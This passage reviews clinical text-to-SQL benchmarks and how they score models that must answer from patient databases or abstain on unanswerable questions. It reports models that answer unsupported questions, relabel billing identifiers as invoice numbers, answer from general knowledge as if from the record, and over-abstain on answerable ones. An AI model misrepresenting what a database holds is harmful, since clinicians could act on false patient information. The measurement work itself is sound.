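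If the table is meant to list every dose, the empty result supports the answer that the patient received no insulin after the high result, just as a complete drug list can show that a patient isn't taking warfarin. Qiao and colleagues instead treat the request as unsupported and expect the system to return "NULL" with evidence of what is missing. Either label is reasonable, but a dataset has to use one of them, and the system has to be told which reply is expected.

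A query can also return nothing because it used the wrong search term. In an example from *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), the question was when a patient's respiratory rate was first below 23 that day. The system searched under a standard code for respiratory rate, found nothing and reported that there was no such observation. The database used a different code, and the correct answer was 2 a.m. A clinician who trusted the reply might conclude that the patient had been breathing fast all day.

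### Questions from hospital staff

For *EHRSQL*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) asked staff at Konyang University Hospital in South Korea what they often look for in structured patient records. They received 1,742 questions from 222 people, including physicians, nurses, and insurance and records staff. The respondents did not see the database schema, so they couldn't fit their questions to its columns. They did see examples of what not to ask, such as questions that were ambiguous, needed outside knowledge or concerned the reasons for clinical decisions.

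Some people asked such questions anyway, and the researchers kept these as the unanswerable part of the dataset, along with questions that the schema didn't cover. This part includes questions about a drug's side effects, a patient's next check-up, diagnoses from other departments and whether a patient has signed a consent form. After merging duplicates and adding variants, the researchers had 174 answerable question templates and 56 unanswerable ones. A program filled the gaps in the templates with values from two public databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, which covers intensive care units at many US hospitals.

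A third of the validation and test questions are unanswerable, but the researchers chose that share. The poll can't show how often staff would ask for missing information, because its instructions discouraged such questions.

The researchers also made questions about hospital costs answerable by adding a cost table to both databases and filling it with randomly generated amounts. A missing column makes a question unanswerable for every patient. Adding one can therefore make thousands of questions answerable at once, whereas in clinical notes each omission has to be fixed separately.

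EHRSQL doesn't test questions whose query returns nothing, because the program kept an answerable question only if its query returned at least one valid answer. Its unanswerable questions are easy to recognise. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple classifier given only the words of the question rated a random unanswerable question as more likely to be unanswerable than a random answerable one 95.5% of the time. In the data the paper examined, the unanswerable questions came from about 16 short templates with a median length of 17 characters, while the answerable ones were full questions.

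### A score with a penalty for wrong answers

*Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which research teams worked on the same test. The organisers added harder unanswerable questions, such as requests for columns that don't exist. The test had 934 answerable and 233 unanswerable questions about 100 patients from MIMIC-IV.

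The organisers used a reliability score, RS(*c*), where *c* is the penalty for a wrong answer:

- A correct answer to an answerable question scores 1.
- Abstaining on an unanswerable question scores 1.
- Abstaining on an answerable question scores 0.
- A wrong answer to an answerable question, or any answer to an unanswerable one, scores −*c*.

The overall score is the average multiplied by 100. If *R* is the number of questions that earn a point, *W* the number that incur the penalty and *N* the total,

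RS(*c*) = 100 × (*R* − *cW*)/*N*.

The organisers reported scores with penalties of 0, 10 and *N* (1,167), and used RS(10) for the official ranking. More than 100 people signed up and eight teams finished. The table shows six of these teams, with *R* and *W* calculated from the published scores.

| Team | *R* | *W* | RS(0) | RS(10) | RS(*N*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST | 1,029 | 8 | 88.17 | 81.32 | −711.83 |
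| PromptMind | 964 | 9 | 82.60 | 74.89 | −817.40 |
| AIRI NLP | 804 | 29 | 68.89 | 44.04 | −2,831.11 |
| LTRC-IIITH | 780 | 27 | 66.84 | 43.70 | −2,633.16 |
| Saama Technologies | 621 | 20 | 53.21 | 36.08 | −1,946.79 |
| Project PRIMUS | 165 | 849 | 14.14 | −713.37 | about −84,900 |
| Always abstain | 233 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The penalty can reverse a ranking. AIRI NLP earned 24 more points than LTRC-IIITH but made two more penalised errors, so LTRC-IIITH moves ahead once the penalty is above 12 points per error. Saama Technologies earned 183 fewer points than AIRI NLP but overtakes it at a penalty of about 20. Above about 99.5, even the winning system scores lower than one that always abstains.

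A higher penalty also raises the confidence needed to answer. If *p* is the probability that the system's answer is correct and *ε* the probability that the question is unanswerable, Song and colleagues calculate that the system should answer when

*p* ≥ (*c* + *ε*)/(1 + *c*).

With a penalty of 10, the threshold is at least 91%.

Some of the leading methods would be hard to reproduce in a hospital. The third-placed team, ProbGate, set its confidence threshold using the known share of unanswerable questions in the validation set, a figure a hospital wouldn't have. PromptMind's method is easier to transfer because it answered only if three language models agreed on the query, but it requires running all three on each question.

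### Results since the shared task

Later experiments used different questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o, by then an old model, on EHRSQL questions, only 3% of which were unanswerable. On the shared task's scale, it scored 8 with a penalty of 1 and −302 with a penalty of 9, while abstaining on every question would have scored 3. GPT-4o answered a third of the unanswerable questions, and 46% of all its answers were wrong.

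They then added two small classifiers that read the model's reasoning, its queries and the results. One can stop the model if the question looks unanswerable, and the other can withhold an answer that looks wrong. With a penalty of 1, this raised the score to 24, and the share of questions answered fell from 84% to 55%. With a penalty of 9, the system abstained on almost every question and scored 3 again. Abstaining was correct because GPT-4o wasn't reliable enough for that penalty, but a clinician would have got almost no answers.

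Some researchers set the score's penalty to zero, which brings back the incentive to guess. *FastOMOP* (2026), for example, reports this score, RS(0), as one of its main measures and tests abstention separately on 20 out-of-scope questions.

Qiao and colleagues tested newer models on the kind of absence that EHRSQL leaves out. They wrote pairs of questions about MIMIC-IV that differ in one condition, so that the records support an answer to only one question in each pair. The columns always exist, but the database may lack a whole record, a value within a record or, as in the insulin example, a combination of records that meets the question's conditions.

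| Model | Correct when the records support an answer | Correct when they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 53.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.4% | 37.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 28.5% |

The last column counts an abstention as correct only if the model also found evidence of what was missing. GPT-4.1 returned "NULL" for 80.6% of the unsupported questions, so its false-answer rate was at most 19.4%, but only 35.3% of those "NULL" replies had the necessary evidence. The stricter standard makes sense for a database because a model may also return "NULL" when its query fails, as in the respiratory rate example.

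GPT-5.4 did worst when the records existed but no combination of them met the question's conditions. It handled 43.2% of these questions correctly, compared with 58.3% when a whole record was missing and 65.8% when a value was missing. For example, a model can find the insulin dose and the potassium result but overlook that they are in the wrong order.

### Checking the query before it runs

SCARE tests a separate checker that receives a question, the database schema and a query that another model wrote. The checker has to keep the query if it is correct, repair it if it is wrong, or reject the question as ambiguous or unanswerable. The benchmark has 4,200 items, split equally among correct queries, wrong queries, ambiguous questions and unanswerable questions.

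Its unanswerable questions are small talk ("What's the weather like today?"), requests for things SQL can't do, and requests for columns the database doesn't have. Ambiguous questions may be too short ("BP?"), contain a vague word ("enough doses") or make an unclear reference ("the patient from last week"). By this standard, many DiSCQ questions would count as ambiguous.

GPT-4o drafted the new questions, three computer science graduate students independently judged whether each fitted its category, and the benchmark includes only questions they all approved. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.86 to 0.91 for each pair and 0.88 for all three. Agreement was lower on Natural Questions and TyDi QA, probably because the databases here have only 50 to 112 columns, so an annotator can check them all. But the students were also judging questions written to fit a category, which is easier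 than labelling clinicians' own questions.

Lee and colleagues compared several ways of using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker. Rejecting an answerable question counts as over-abstention.

| Method | Over-abstention | Correct queries kept correct | Wrong queries repaired | Unanswerable questions recognised | Ambiguous questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the question, then check the query | 20.5% | 80.4% | 42.5% | 93.0% | 36.4% |
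| Do both in one step | 1.5% | 97.9% | 49.6% | 70.7% | 31.6% |
| One step, with the classifier's verdict and repeated checks | 4.1% | 95.9% | 53.8% | 86.8% | 39.0% |

The separate classifier recognised far more unanswerable questions than the one-step checker, but it also rejected a fifth of the answerable ones. This may be because the classifier saw only the question and the schema, while the one-step checker also saw a finished query, which can make a question look answerable. The one-step checker recognised 98.0% of the small talk but only 53.6% of the new questions about plausible missing columns, so small talk is a poor test of whether a system will invent an address that isn't in the database. No method repaired much more than half of the wrong queries.

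Ambiguity was the hardest category for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but this depended on the model. With a separate classifier, GPT-5 mini recognised 73.7% of the ambiguous questions. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), a study with healthcare professionals, found that benchmark-style tests can substantially underrepresent the ambiguity of real questions.

### When the answer comes from general medical knowledge

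M3 connects a language model to MIMIC-IV and shows the user the SQL behind each answer. Its developers tested it on 100 of the shared task's unanswerable questions, using gpt-oss-20B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. A panel with clinical and technical expertise sorted the replies:

| Reply | Number |
|---|---|
| Abstained | 69 |
| Gave a query result under the wrong name | 12 |
| Answered from general medical knowledge | 15 |
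| Other, such as a request for clarification | 4 |

One of the 12 mislabelled results was for a question about the invoice numbers of female patients who were still alive. The database has no invoice numbers, so the model returned billing event identifiers and called them invoice numbers. Showing the SQL helps only users who can read it, and many people who need such a system can't read SQL.

The 15 general-knowledge replies included summaries of the side effects of propofol, an anaesthetic, and recommended treatments for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The benchmark counts all 15 replies as errors because the database doesn't contain this information.

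Whether these replies count as correct greatly affects the score. On 100 answerable questions, the same model answered 93 correctly and seven incorrectly. Combining the two samples in the shared task's proportions gives an RS(0) of about 88, the same as the winning team's, but an RS(10) of about −30, because the model makes many more penalised errors. Counting the 15 general-knowledge replies as correct would raise RS(10) to about 3, still below the 20 that always abstaining would score. These are rough estimates from small samples, and M3's panel accepted some answers that the shared task's automatic scoring might have rejected.

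Counting the 15 replies as errors is right when testing whether a system keeps to its source. But giving them the same penalty as the invented invoice numbers seems too harsh when estimating harm, because a nurse who asks about the side effects of propofol wants general information and a correct summary is useful. The panel did not report how many of the 15 replies were medically correct, so their value is unknown.

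General knowledge can't replace the record when a question is about a particular patient. A hospital could therefore allow general answers to other questions, as long as the reply states that the information didn't come from the database. It would then need to check those answers for medical accuracy, which the reliability score doesn't measure.
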